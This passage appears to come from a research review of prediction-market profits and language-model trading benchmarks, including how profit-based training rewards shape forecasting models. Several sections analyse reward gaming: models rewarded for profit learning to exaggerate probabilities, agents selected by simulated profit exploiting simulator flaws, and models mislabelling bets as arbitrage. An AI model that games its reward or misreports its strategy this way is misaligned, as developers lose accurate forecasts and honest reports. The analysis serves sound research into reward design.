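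Jia and Sun also copied some of these accounts with real money. Their program made 20 purchases of about $1 each, within five minutes of the original trade, and lost $3.04. A simulated version made 283 purchases and gained $44.18, but one trade on the cryptocurrency ether made $56.07, and the rest lost $11.89 overall. These samples are far too small to show whether copying works. The prices are more informative, because the program paid more than the original trader in 13 of the 20 cases, and the median difference was 1 cent a share. Makers on Kalshi earn only about 1 or 2 cents a share, so if the original traders profit in the same way, someone who copies them can miss most of the gain.

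### Knowing whether and knowing when

*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examines what skilled accounts might be skilled at, using geopolitical questions that Polymarket lists with several deadlines, such as whether the United States would strike Iran by February 28, March 31 or December 31. A trader can profit on such a contract by knowing whether the event will happen or when.

On February 21, 2026, a week before the strike, the February 28 contract cost 20 cents and the December 31 contract cost 75. Traders therefore thought a strike that year was 75% likely. If it came at all, they gave it a chance of 20/75, or about 27%, of coming by the end of February. Fan and colleagues treat a YES share on February 28 as 0.27 of a bet on a strike by December, plus a bet on the date. This is how the profit on a 20-cent share divides, in cents:

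| Result | From whether | From when | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike by February 28 | +6.7 | +73.3 | +80 |
| Strike later in the year | +6.7 | −26.7 | −20 |
| No strike by December 31 | −20 | 0 | −20 |

Fan and colleagues applied this split to 9.3 million trades by 491,000 accounts. To test for luck, they randomly flipped the side of each account's trades, flipping all its trades on the same question together. Of the 13,241 accounts with timing profits or losses on at least five questions, 7.8% passed a test that 5% should pass by luck. After allowing for luck, they estimate that between 1.4% and 3.8% were skilled at timing. For predicting whether events would happen, 5.0% passed, so they found almost no skill.

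That last result is weaker than it looks. Flipping the sides on five questions gives only 32 combinations, so an account with five questions can pass only if it made money on all five. A good forecaster who was wrong once would fail. Among accounts with at least ten questions, the estimated share with skill rises to about 1.7% for whether and to between 7.0% and 10.7% for when. Of the accounts that showed timing skill on the earlier questions, 22.5% showed it again on the later ones, compared with 9.0% of other accounts.

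Yet the accounts skilled at timing don't seem to know when events will happen. Fan and colleagues tried to predict whether an event would happen within the next three days, first from prices alone and then from prices plus what each group of accounts had bought in the past day. Adding the purchases didn't improve the predictions.

A likely explanation is that many of these accounts are makers. Accounts with significant timing profits posted the offer in 62% of their trading, compared with 36% for other accounts. A maker who sells February contracts to people who fear an imminent strike can make a timing profit when the strike comes in June, without having predicted that date. The maker only needs buyers to expect events too soon on average.

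### How much of the profit comes from insiders

Some of the accounts with the best records probably had inside information. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by Mitts and Ofir, estimates that suspicious bets on Polymarket made $143 million in profit between February 2024 and February 2026. They flagged 210,718 account-market pairs based on the size, timing, direction and profitability of the bets, so the average profit was $679 per pair. They consider the total a lower bound because they left out positions below $500 and looked only at purchases. But because they used profitability to flag bets, the total probably also includes a lot of luck. ACDC, an anti-corruption nonprofit, also selected for winners when it linked 152 accounts to $8 million in profits on military markets. The accounts won 97.2% of the time, but ACDC found them by looking for new accounts that had won a longshot bet, according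 to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). ACDC also found that large bets at 35 cents or less won 52% of the time in military markets, far more than their prices implied. This evidence is more convincing because it counts losing bets too. Individual cases are harder to judge. After the New York Times questioned one trader's winning Senate bets, Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*, found a broader trading history that suggested other explanations. Akey and colleagues conclude that insider trading probably doesn't explain the largest winners.

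### Forecasting or execution

Della Vedova concludes that profit comes from execution, while Gomez-Cram and his colleagues conclude that it goes to an informed minority. They studied many of the same accounts, and much of their disagreement comes from how they define skill.

Take an account that buys YES at 48 cents when the midpoint is 50. A minute later the midpoint is 53, and over many such trades the shares pay off 55% of the time. The average profit is 7 cents a share, which has three parts:

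| Part of the profit | Cents per share | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| From 48, the price paid, to 50, the midpoint | 2 | Posting an offer and waiting |
| From 50 to 53, a minute later | 3 | Reacting to news before others |
| From 53 to 55, the true value | 2 | Forecasting better than the market |

Della Vedova's measure of direction captures only the account's 55% win rate, and the low price counts as good execution. The random-sides test classifies the account as skilled because it would have lost money by taking the other side. Akey and colleagues would describe it as a successful account that posts offers. All three descriptions are correct, but only the last 2 cents would count as an accuracy edge over a price that had absorbed the news.

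The bots' early buying is the biggest difficulty for the execution view, because buying early isn't profitable in itself. In Della Vedova's framework, someone who buys a contract at 50 cents and wins has executed better than someone who buys the same contract at 85 cents and wins. But suppose a contract costs 50 cents eight days before it resolves, and three days before, it is equally likely to cost 85 or 15 cents. If these prices are fair, the early buyer wins half the time and someone who waits and pays 85 cents wins 85% of the time, so both break even on average.

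To profit from being early, an account must either beat chance at picking the side whose price will rise or buy shares for less than they are worth at the time. Picking the side that will rise is forecasting, even if the trader sells before the event and never considers its outcome. Buying below value might only require posting offers in new contracts, where spreads are wide and few market makers compete. The measured 70% advantage from timing could come from either, so it doesn't show that the bots can't forecast.

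Their win rate of 49.9% also doesn't show whether they have forecasting skill, because it doesn't account for the prices they paid. An account that buys shares only at 40 cents and wins 49.9% of the time is either an excellent forecaster or trading with very careless counterparties.

The informed-minority view has a similar gap, because an account that always buys within a second of a goal will repeatedly pass the random-sides test. Gomez-Cram observes that the minority reacts to news immediately, but this fits fast traders at least as well as it fits people with good judgment.

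Execution probably explains most of the profit that isn't luck. The winners in Akey and colleagues' data mostly post offers. So do the accounts with lasting timing skill, whose purchases don't help to predict events. But some accounts may well be good forecasters. To find them, researchers could recalculate each account's profit as if it had bought at the midpoint an hour later, as for news trades. If an account still made money at those prices over many unrelated events, its profit would be hard to explain without forecasting skill or inside information.

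## Language models trading with real and simulated money

Polymarket's blockchain records an account's trades but not the software behind them, so outsiders can't tell which profitable accounts use a language model. Most evidence on how these models trade comes from experiments that give a model real money or a simulated account and measure its profit or loss. Most of the models have lost money, although most of the experiments gave them few ways to earn a profit.

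### Six models with $10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let six leading models trade on Kalshi with $10,000 each from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own recent results, and could search the web, take notes and trade. From February 9, the models also traded with real money on Polymarket. They could search all of Polymarket, but on Kalshi they had a fixed list of 29 series of markets.

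| Model | Kalshi return, 57 days | Kalshi trades | Polymarket return, 4 weeks | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | −1.85% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | −1.81% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 0.00% | 0 |

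Zhang and colleagues report an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket over the same four weeks. They suggest that the models did better when they could choose their own markets, or that Polymarket's prices were more favorable, but say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The gap is probably smaller than this, because the 22.6% seems to include losses from before the Polymarket trading began. By their own figures, the average Kalshi account was down 13.8% on February 14 and finished down 24%, so it lost only about 10% of its starting money in the last 23 days. The models also traded less on Polymarket, about 17 times a day between them compared with 51 on Kalshi. Fees may have contributed to the gap too, because Polymarket had only just begun to charge them.

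The Kalshi results mostly measure weather forecasting, because between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were on the weather. In those markets, a model with a search engine may be trading against people with specialized forecasts.

The results also depend on when the experiment ended. Grok 4.20 would have looked like a profitable forecaster if the experiment had ended on February 6, when it was up 15.5% after 17 days of correct predictions about weather and financial markets. Five days later, it lost 9% in one afternoon when several related positions went wrong together.

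Four newer models traded simulated money for three days in March. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%, but three days is far too short to compare them. The simulation also filled every order, whereas the exchanges often rejected the real-money models' orders because nobody would take the other side. All ten models are now well behind the best available, so the losses are weak evidence of how current models would do.

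### Whether profit can be gamed

A model can't have memorized the result of an event that hasn't happened, and in that sense Zhang and colleagues are right that real exchanges provide "objective ground truth that cannot be gamed or overfitted". But their main measure, account value, counts all profit equally, and profit can come from many things other than forecasting.

They acknowledge that buying a contract at 99 cents is almost no test of forecasting ability. Yet a model that spent all day buying contracts whose outcomes were already decided would have risen in the rankings, as would one that bought NO on overpriced longshots. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best of the six returns on Polymarket, and it never traded. The models' instructions also described a second way to profit, by buying a contract and reselling it before it settled.

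The design blocked most of the strategies that need no forecasting. The models could only place orders that traded immediately, so they couldn't earn the spread or collect rewards for posted offers. With at least 15 minutes between decisions, they couldn't reach stale quotes before other traders, and the prices they saw were sometimes out of date. Their Kalshi and Polymarket accounts ran separately, which ruled out buying one half of a pair on each exchange. They could have bought a complete set within one exchange, but few profitable sets would have lasted until a model's next turn.

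### Betting on the outcome

Other benchmarks restrict the model even more. Prophet Arena asks only for a probability and leaves the betting to a fixed rule. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave 23 models the same news and market prices for 1,367 Kalshi events. The rule then bet $1 on each contract, on the side with the higher expected return according to the model. These are the results for five of the models, and for a forecaster who simply repeats the market price:

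| Forecaster | Brier score | Money back per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 94.3 cents |
| Market price | 0.187 | 89.9 cents |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 86.4 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 90.9 cents |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 88.3 cents |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 80.5 cents |

The most accurate of the five models lost the least and the least accurate lost the most, but the order of the other three differed between accuracy and returns. Grok 4 was second in accuracy and fourth in returns. This is only weak evidence that accuracy and profit diverge, because the returns have margins of error of 4 to 10 cents. GPT-5's result is more interesting, because it was about as accurate as the market price, or slightly more, and still lost almost 6 cents per dollar.

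The betting rule probably explains much of that loss. It requires a bet on every contract, even when the model's estimate is within a cent of the price, so the spread can easily exceed any advantage. It also requires the same stake on a 2-cent contract as on a 90-cent one. Bürgi and colleagues weighted Kalshi contracts in the same way and found an average loss of 20%. None of the five models did worse than that, although the two studies cover different contracts.

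Yang and colleagues leave out forecasts made less than three hours before an event resolves, because by then market prices reflect news faster than the models' forecasts do. Some models were more accurate than the market when the event was still far off.

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) let models skip contracts. Seven models each considered about 5,100 Polymarket contracts, using the order book and news from a single moment between February 6 and 12, 2026. If a model was more than 60% confident, a simulator bought up to $10 of shares at the posted offers and held them until the contract settled. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash gained 17.6% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gained 6.2%. The other five lost between 9% and 25%.

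The two gains could easily be luck. The benchmark reports each model's Sharpe ratio, here the average return on a trade divided by the standard deviation of those returns. It was 0.02 for MiMo and 0.01 for Gemini. Even if both models had bet on all 5,100 contracts and every bet had been independent, their average returns would be only about 1.4 and 0.7 standard errors above zero. A few winning longshots, some returning more than 1,000%, strongly affected the totals. Three of the losing models had ratios of around −0.2, which is much harder to explain by chance.

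The models also had to name the strategy behind each trade. DeepSeek V3.2 labeled 15% of its trades as arbitrage and lost 35% on them, while MiMo lost 31% on the trades it gave that label. Real arbitrage shouldn't lose a third of the money, so these must have been ordinary bets. The rules also made real arbitrage difficult, because a model could buy both YES and NO on the same contract only if it stated more than 60% confidence in each.

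One benchmark, *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026), does let models post offers and wait. It replays Kalshi's order books from January 2026 for a Bitcoin price, a New York temperature and two football contracts. Every five minutes, an agent with $1,000 per event can post, cancel or accept offers. Arora and Malpani tested GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, against a random trader and Bollinger Bands, a well-known price-pattern rule. The rule buys when a price falls two standard deviations below its recent average and sells when it rises equally far above.

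| Trader | Total profit | Contracts traded | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollinger Bands | +$66.68 | 714 | +9.3 cents |
| Random trader | −$5.13 | 83 | −6.2 cents |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −$110.62 | 2,077 | −5.3 cents |

The price-pattern rule made money without using any facts about the events, but $64.10 of its profit came from the Bitcoin contracts, and four events are too few to show that the rule works. The language model lost slightly less per contract than the random trader, but it lost about 20 times as much in total, mainly because it traded 25 times as many contracts.

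GPT-4.1 nano saw prices but no news, so it had very little to base a forecast on. Its instructions suggested a way to profit without forecasting, which was to post offers inside the spread and pay a quarter of the taker's fee. It still lost money, so access to market making evidently isn't enough for a weak model to profit.

*LiveTradeBench*, another benchmark, has models divide a portfolio among YES and NO positions using prices and news. Here is what the designs allowed:

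| Benchmark | Ways to profit | Ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction Arena | Betting on outcomes, reselling, buying sets on one exchange | Posted offers, speed, pairs across exchanges, rewards |
| Prophet Arena | A $1 bet on every contract | Everything else, including skipping a contract |
| PolyBench | Bets held until settlement | Posted offers, reselling, speed, pairs across exchanges, rewards |
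| PredictionMarketBench | Betting on outcomes, reselling, posted offers | Speed, pairs across exchanges, rewards |
| *LiveTradeBench* (2025) | Dividing money among YES and NO positions | Posted offers, speed, pairs across exchanges, rewards |

These models' losses are evidence about directional betting by the models of late 2025 and early 2026. An agent that could trade in milliseconds, post offers and use several exchanges might learn to trade quite differently.

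### Good predictions that lose and bad ones that profit

A model can also become better at predicting but worse at trading. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small Qwen model to predict whether the Bitcoin market would rise, stay flat or fall the next day. The model traded Bitcoin itself rather than event contracts, so its only source of profit was the direction of the price. After training, it predicted more days correctly than the original model but earned less in simulated trading. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

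The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how far Bitcoin moved. Suppose a model is right on eight days that each earn 1% and wrong on two days that each lose 6%. It is 80% accurate but loses about 4% overall. Jang and colleagues describe the result as a mismatch between the reward and the goal. The model never had to give a probability, so the result doesn't show that accurate probabilities lose money.

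Wang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the forecasts fixed and changing only the trading. They took 58 bets that an AI agent had proposed on Polymarket and calculated what five different rules would have earned from them:

| Rule | Bets made | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every bet | 58 | −10.7% |
| Stakes in proportion to the disagreement with the price | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on each bet with a disagreement above 5 points | 48 | −9.3% |
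| $10 on each bet that passed the agent's screening | 42 | −4.7% |
| The same 42 bets, with stakes based on the Kelly criterion | 42 | +15.9% |

The forecasts scored worse than always saying 50%, which would have given a Brier score of 0.25. They scored 0.329 on resolved bets and 0.258 on the resolved bets that also passed screening. So the profit in the last row came from a forecaster with no apparent skill.

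The agent did especially badly when its estimate was far from the market price, as the second row shows. In one case from March 2026, the market price implied a 65% chance that crude oil would settle at $100 or more by the end of the month, and the agent estimated 18%. One of its main reasons was a note on Polymarket's page that the conflict had pushed oil above "70+". The agent proposed staking 18% of its money on NO.

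The last two rows use the same bets, so they differ only because of the stake sizes. The agent staked (p − q)/(4(1 − q)) of its money, a quarter of what the Kelly criterion recommends, where p is its probability estimate and q is the price. When its estimate is 5 points above the price, it stakes 12.5% of its money on a 90-cent contract but only 1.9% on a 35-cent one, before any caps.

This shifts money toward expensive contracts, which tend to be slightly underpriced. The agent also looked for markets with signs of longshot bias, and all seven open positions in its live account were on NO. It could only accept posted offers, so it couldn't earn the spread, but it could profit from overpriced longshots. Some of the 15.9% may have come from this, though 42 bets are too few to tell. With equal stakes on a larger set of 132 bets, the return was 5.9% (95% confidence interval −4.5% to 16.1%).

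### Selecting agents by profit

None of these experiments rewarded a model for profit over many rounds. The closest case is *Algorithmic Trading in Idiosyncratic-Payoff Markets* (Agha, 2026), an undergraduate thesis at Claremont McKenna College about a system that belongs to the author's company. Agha ran about 500 trading agents in a simulation of Polymarket for 34 days in March and April 2026. All the agents used a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, a language model. Each followed one of 38 strategies, and they differed in settings such as how much to stake and when to sell.

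The system scored each agent on its total profit and number of trades, giving less weight to short records. The score didn't include the accuracy of the agent's probabilities. The system then deleted some of the worst agents and replaced them with slightly altered copies of the best agents or mixtures of them. It did this 1,090 times, replacing about 2,490 agents in total.

By the end, the agents had turned a simulated $1 million into a profit of $24.0 million. Four strategies produced 83% of it, and all four failed when Agha tried them with real money. These are the three that mattered most:

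| Strategy | Simulated profit | Profit with real money | Real trades won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage with Kalshi | $8.32 million | −$44 | 4.5% of 290 |
| Tail-risk hedge | $7.55 million | −$1,493 | 0 of 250 |
| Crypto fair value | $3.98 million | −$11 | 0 of 15 |

The agents had probably adapted to the simulator rather than the market. For example, the simulator only roughly estimated how their orders would move prices, and it ignored the effect of repeated buying. The real accounts were all on Polymarket, so the "arbitrage" probably lacked the offsetting share on Kalshi and was a bet that Polymarket's price would move toward Kalshi's.

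When the language model had no estimate for a question, it returned a probability of exactly 50%, and the trading software treated this as a real forecast. A YES share priced at 7 cents then appeared underpriced by 43 cents, so the software placed a large bet. With real money, 300 of these purchases lost $1,494. The tail-risk hedge lost almost exactly the same amount, so the two sets of trades were probably mostly the same.

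Agha attributes the loss to software faults, which a fix on April 20 largely removed. But the selection procedure seems to have rewarded the same behavior. If the simulated trades resembled the real ones, the second most profitable strategy in the simulation was buying longshots the model had no opinion about.

### Whether disagreeing with the market paid

The main claim of Agha's thesis is that the agents made more money when the language model disagreed more with the market. Agha compared each agent's trades with one another and estimated that profit rose by $245 per unit of disagreement, or about $25 per ten percentage points. When Agha randomly shuffled the disagreements within each agent's record 1,000 times, no shuffle produced an effect as large.

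The shuffling test doesn't rule out that the effect comes from how extreme the price is, which the disagreement measure partly reflects. If the model outputs 50% by default, its disagreement is just the distance between the price and 50 cents. After accounting for that distance, the effect falls from $245 to $16, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among trades where the model gave a real estimate, the effect is $142.

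Even this doesn't show that disagreement is reliably profitable. In the full data, more disagreement went with lower profit in the first half of the period (−$87) and higher profit in the second half (+$331). Agha attributes the reversal to improvements in the system, which is possible, but all these figures come from the simulator that credited the failed strategies with $19.9 million.

Of the agents in the top tenth by average profit in the first half of their trades, 81% were still in the top tenth in the second half. In a real market this consistency would suggest skill, but here it could also mean that an agent kept exploiting the same flaw in the simulation.

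The system's successful trades look more like buying favorites than forecasting. According to Agha, the agents that survived longest made small trades on nearly certain outcomes. With real money, purchases of NO won 71% of the time and made $311, and one strategy won 99.4% of its 340 trades and made $105. Agha doesn't disclose that strategy, but its high win rate and small profit suggest that it bought contracts priced close to a dollar. A few weeks isn't long enough to judge a strategy whose losses are rare but large.

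Overall, the real accounts lost $1,220 on closed trades, or 7.2% of the $16,825 deposited, though gains on open positions roughly offset the loss. After the April 20 fix, the system made $124 on 784 trades in eight days.

### AI agents as arbitrageurs and market makers

Well-documented cases of language models profiting from arbitrage or market making are hard to find. The programs that Doshi and others describe have made millions of dollars this way, but nothing in the records shows that language models choose the programs' trades. In the short Bitcoin contracts, quotes adjust too quickly for a language model to reason about each trade.

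A model could instead write a fast conventional program. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn a written trading idea into a program that carries it out. The ideas include complete-set arbitrage and market making with a limit on inventory. The main tests use a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which either writes the program directly or designs the strategy first.

In 180 attempts with each method on controlled tasks, 35 direct programs and 20 designed ones passed every check. Another 240 attempts at strategies from real sources produced no confirmed passes. A larger model might do better, but failures would be easy to miss because 99% of the benchmark's scheduled runs on past market data finished. For example, a program meant to buy complete sets can leave out the NO share and still run normally. It would then be betting only on YES, and any profit would depend on the outcome.

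## Profit as a reward for training forecasting models

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training adjusts the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. The model learns whatever raises the reward, even if its developers wanted something else.

Suppose the developers want accurate probabilities but reward the model for trading profit. An event has a 60% chance of happening, and YES and NO shares both cost 50 cents. One version of the model forecasts 45%, so it buys a NO share and loses 10 cents on average. Another version forecasts 90%, so it buys a YES share and gains 10 cents on average. The first forecast is more accurate, with an expected Brier score of 0.2625 compared with 0.33, but training would push the model toward the second.

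A version that says 60% or 51% would also buy one YES share and gain 10 cents. With one-share bets, the model can learn which side of the price to take, but it gets the same reward for every forecast on that side.

### How bet size affects the forecast a model learns

Developers might try to fix this by having the model bet more when it disagrees more with the price. Let p be the model's forecast, q the price and t the true chance, and suppose the model buys 2(p − q) YES shares, or NO shares if the number is negative. The expected profit is

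2(p − q)(t − q).

In this formula, profit is linear in the forecast p. If YES is priced below its true chance, the most profitable forecast is 100%, whatever that chance is. The larger bets make this problem worse because the model earns more by exaggerating.

But the formula assumes that the model can buy any number of shares at the same price. In practice, a large order uses up the cheapest offers first. Suppose the price climbs steadily from q to p as the model buys. The average price is then halfway between the two, which adds (p − q)/2 to the cost of each share, or (p − q)² in total. Subtracting this cost gives

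2(p − q)(t − q) − (p − q)² = (t − q)² − (p − t)².

The first term on the right depends only on how wrong the market is, so the model can't change it. The second is zero when the forecast equals the true probability, which is when profit is highest. The right-hand side also equals the model's accuracy advantage over the market.

For the event in the example, the expected profits in cents are:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | One share | 2(p − q) shares at a fixed price | 2(p − q) shares at a rising price |
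|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2625 | −10 | −1 | −1.25 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.2400 | +10 | +2 | +1 |
| 90% | 0.3300 | +10 | +8 | −8 |

The last column rewards accuracy only because each share moves the price by exactly the right amount. The most profitable forecast would be 55% if each share moved the price twice as much, and 70% if each moved it half as much. A model trained on profit in real order books could therefore learn to state different probabilities for the same event, depending on how many shares were on offer.

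### Models that profit while less accurate than the market

Anri Gu and four colleagues prove a general version of this result in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*. If a model sizes its bets to match a scoring rule, as 2(p − q) matches the Brier score, its expected profit is its accuracy edge, plus its divergence from the market, minus its liquidity loss. One of Gu's co-authors, Nicole Kagan, works at Kalshi Research, and Kalshi benefits from evidence that accurate forecasters can profit on its exchange.

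For the Brier score, the divergence is (p − q)², and the liquidity loss is the extra amount a trader pays because their own buying raises the price. In a market with plenty of shares on offer, the liquidity loss is close to zero but the divergence isn't. The 90% forecast in the table has an accuracy edge of −8 cents and a divergence of 16 cents, so its profit is 8 cents.

Gu and colleagues tested the formula on 94,453 past forecasts for Kalshi and Polymarket questions, from 18 combinations of a model and a prompt. Their simulated bets didn't move prices, so there was no liquidity loss. These are some of the results, as a percentage of the money bet, with letters for different prompts:

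| Model | Accuracy edge | Divergence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | +64.8 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (A) | −50.4 | +45.3 | −5.1 |

Ten of the 18 made a profit, and five of those ten were less accurate than the market by this measure. Of those five, only GPT-5.5 (B) had a profit statistically distinguishable from zero.

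GPT-5.5's profit suggests that its disagreements with the market contained information. It could make money only if the YES shares or the NO shares it considered underpriced paid off more often than their prices implied. But its estimates were too far from the market price. By the same arithmetic, a forecast about a quarter of the way from the price to GPT-5.5's estimate would have been more accurate than either. A forecaster who says 90% when the price is 50 cents and the true probability is 60% exaggerates to the same degree, and a profit reward gives a model no incentive to correct this.

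Equally accurate forecasters can also earn very different rewards. Gu and colleagues created four artificial forecasters that were less accurate than the market by the same amount, but differed in how far they strayed from the market price and how often they were right when they did. Betting in proportion to their disagreement with the price, they lost between 30% and 77% of the money they bet. When all four were instead more accurate than the market by the same amount, they gained between 38% and 49%.

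The researchers also ran a small live test. Gemini 3 Pro traded on Kalshi with $200 for 26 days in April and May 2026, and software adjusted its positions every two hours to match the model's latest forecasts. After 236 filled orders in 129 markets, the account held $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without the three best and three worst trades, the gain was 24%.

More than a quarter of the profit came from one market, on whether the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve would be above 415 million barrels on April 1. The government had announced a large withdrawal, so most traders expected the level to fall. Gemini worked out that the official figure would give the reserve's level at 7 a.m. on a Friday, before any shipments could count, and bought YES at 12 cents. The figure came out a day later, and Gemini sold at 87 cents. This was skill by the replacement test, because Gemini reasoned from public information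 to a better probability than the market's. But one good trade in a $200 account is weak evidence of what the model could earn over a year or with more money.

### Noise, arbitrage and unrealistic simulations

Profit from forecasting is much noisier than profit from arbitrage. If a model buys contracts at about 50 cents that are worth 3 cents more, each bet still gains or loses about 50 cents, so it takes about 1,100 independent bets before the expected profit is twice its standard error. A complete set that costs 98 cents earns 2 cents every time, so a single purchase shows that the strategy works.

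Training runs often update the model on small batches of questions. The run in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), for example, does so after every five questions. If that run rewarded profit, and the model placed one of its 3-cent bets on each question, the model would lose money in 44% of the batches. The updates from those batches would discourage bets that are profitable on average. An arbitrage trade would earn a positive reward in every batch.

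A model trained on profit will therefore probably learn arbitrage first. It could also make the 3-cent forecasting bets, which earn more on average. But training runs are short, and a model that gets a reliable reward from comparing prices may never see enough results to learn much about the events.

Current models can spot such opportunities. In the historical data that Gu and colleagues used, one Kalshi contract was on whether Dallas would get more than two inches of rain in January 2026. YES cost 98 cents, but Gemini 3 estimated the probability at 22%. It based this estimate mainly on the rainfall so far and the forecast, but it also cited an inconsistency in the market as a reason to distrust the price: more than three inches was priced as more likely than more than two, which is logically impossible. A model trained on profit could learn to search for such inconsistencies and ignore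 evidence about the weather.

Developers would probably train on recorded order books, because a model needs thousands of attempts and most of its early bets would lose money. This creates another problem if the simulation always fills the model's orders, because the model can buy the same contracts repeatedly. Suppose a recording shows 15 underpriced pairs of basketball contracts on offer for 16 seconds. On a real exchange, buying them removes the offer. If the simulation leaves it in place, a model that buys once a second can get the same 15 pairs 16 times, for a total of 240.

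Posted offers are just as easy to simulate badly. A program might fill the model's bid whenever the recorded price reaches it, but on a real exchange other bids at that price may be ahead in the queue. By the time the model's bid gets to the front, the remaining sellers may know that the price is about to fall. Agha's system selected agents for simulated profit, and those agents got most of their gains from strategies that failed with real money.

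### What profit rewards that a Brier score doesn't

A model that copies the market price gets a good Brier score but earns nothing by trading. To make money without arbitrage or better execution, a model has to disagree with the price and be right more often than the price implies. Those disagreements also make a forecaster useful to someone who can already look up the price.

A model that can see market prices may simply copy them. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) gave several models access to market prices. All of them moved toward the market's forecast without reliably beating it. Their Brier scores were between 0.186 and 0.215, compared with 0.189 for the market. Hiding the price worsened the scores of the leading companies' models by 0.055 to 0.075, several times more than any improvement from training. A developer who compared a model that could see prices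 with one that couldn't would mostly be measuring the effect of seeing them.

Profit can also reveal useful information in forecasts that are less accurate than the price. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a Brier reward, then simulated a one-share bet on each of 1,265 Polymarket questions. Averaged over seven attempts per question, the model's Brier score was 0.190, much worse than Polymarket's 0.151. Yet its bets cost $433 in total and made a profit of $52.

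The simulation may overstate that profit, because it assumed that the model could buy at the last quoted price plus 1 cent. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, and in a thinly traded contract the best available offer could have been several cents higher. Even the model before training made a simulated profit, despite a Brier score of 0.215. Still, when prices were near 50 cents, the trained model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied, which would cover a fairly wide spread.

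Profit is also a more sensitive test of small disagreements with the market than the Brier score. Suppose a model forecasts 53% when the price is 50 cents, and the true probability is 53%. Its expected Brier score is only 0.0009 better than the market's, and it would need about 4,400 questions for that edge to be twice its standard error. The profit on one-share bets would reach the same threshold after about 1,100. A Brier reward therefore doesn't solve the noise problem, though it does remove the arbitrage profits that would otherwise obscure the forecasting signal.

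### Rewards that don't pay for trading tricks

The simplest alternative to profit is a reward based on the Brier score, with the market price hidden from the model. The model places no orders, so it can't earn anything from arbitrage, speed or the spread, and it scores best on average when it reports its actual probability estimate. Developers also have to stop it from looking up the price. Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites from the model's searches and filtered out pages published after the forecast date.

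Another option is to score the model relative to the market. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) has AI agents submit probabilities for Polymarket questions without trading. An agent's Alpha Score is the market's Brier score, calculated from the midpoint price at the forecast deadline, minus the agent's own Brier score. An agent that copies that price scores zero. The published leaderboard comes from a simulation, so it isn't evidence about real models. By the paper's calculations, if agents typically disagree with the price by 15 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02 requires about 350 forecasts, and an edge of 0.01 requires about 1,400.

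As a training reward, though, the Alpha Score favors the same forecasts as the ordinary Brier score. The market's score on a question is the same whatever the model forecasts, so subtracting it doesn't change which forecast is best. A model that can see the price and can't improve on it still does best by copying it. The subtraction matters more if the model can choose its questions. It could then get an almost perfect Brier score by picking contracts priced at 99 cents and repeating the price, but its Alpha Score would be zero.

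As with news trades, the market price also has to be at least as recent as the model's information. The reference agent for Foresight Arena makes its forecasts in the last ten minutes before the deadline, when the benchmark records the market's price. In thin markets, even a current price may not reflect what traders believe. A contract with a best bid of 10 cents and a best offer of 90 has a midpoint of 50 cents even if nobody thinks the chance is 50%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov reduce this risk by choosing heavily traded contracts.

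Even a relative score can reward a little arbitrage. Suppose YES shares on three candidates cost 45, 30 and 22 cents, and one of the three must win. If a model raises each price by a cent so that they total a dollar, the sum of its three Brier scores will be 0.0003 lower than the market's, whoever wins. Developers can remove this reward by making the market's prices consistent before scoring them.

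Developers who want to use profit anyway can restrict how the model trades. They can give it one recorded price per question and make it hold each bet until the contract settles, so that it can't resell or race to take stale quotes. They can also ban posted offers, so that the model can't earn the spread or platform rewards. But a model with these restrictions could still buy complete sets, or buy NO on every overpriced longshot. It would also earn more by exaggerating its forecasts if its bets grew with the gap between its forecast and the price, and didn't move the price.

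An automated market maker can remove the incentive to exaggerate because it raises the price as the model buys. Gu and colleagues show that if the model buys until the price equals its forecast, the divergence and the liquidity loss cancel, so the model's expected profit equals its accuracy edge (last column of the first table).

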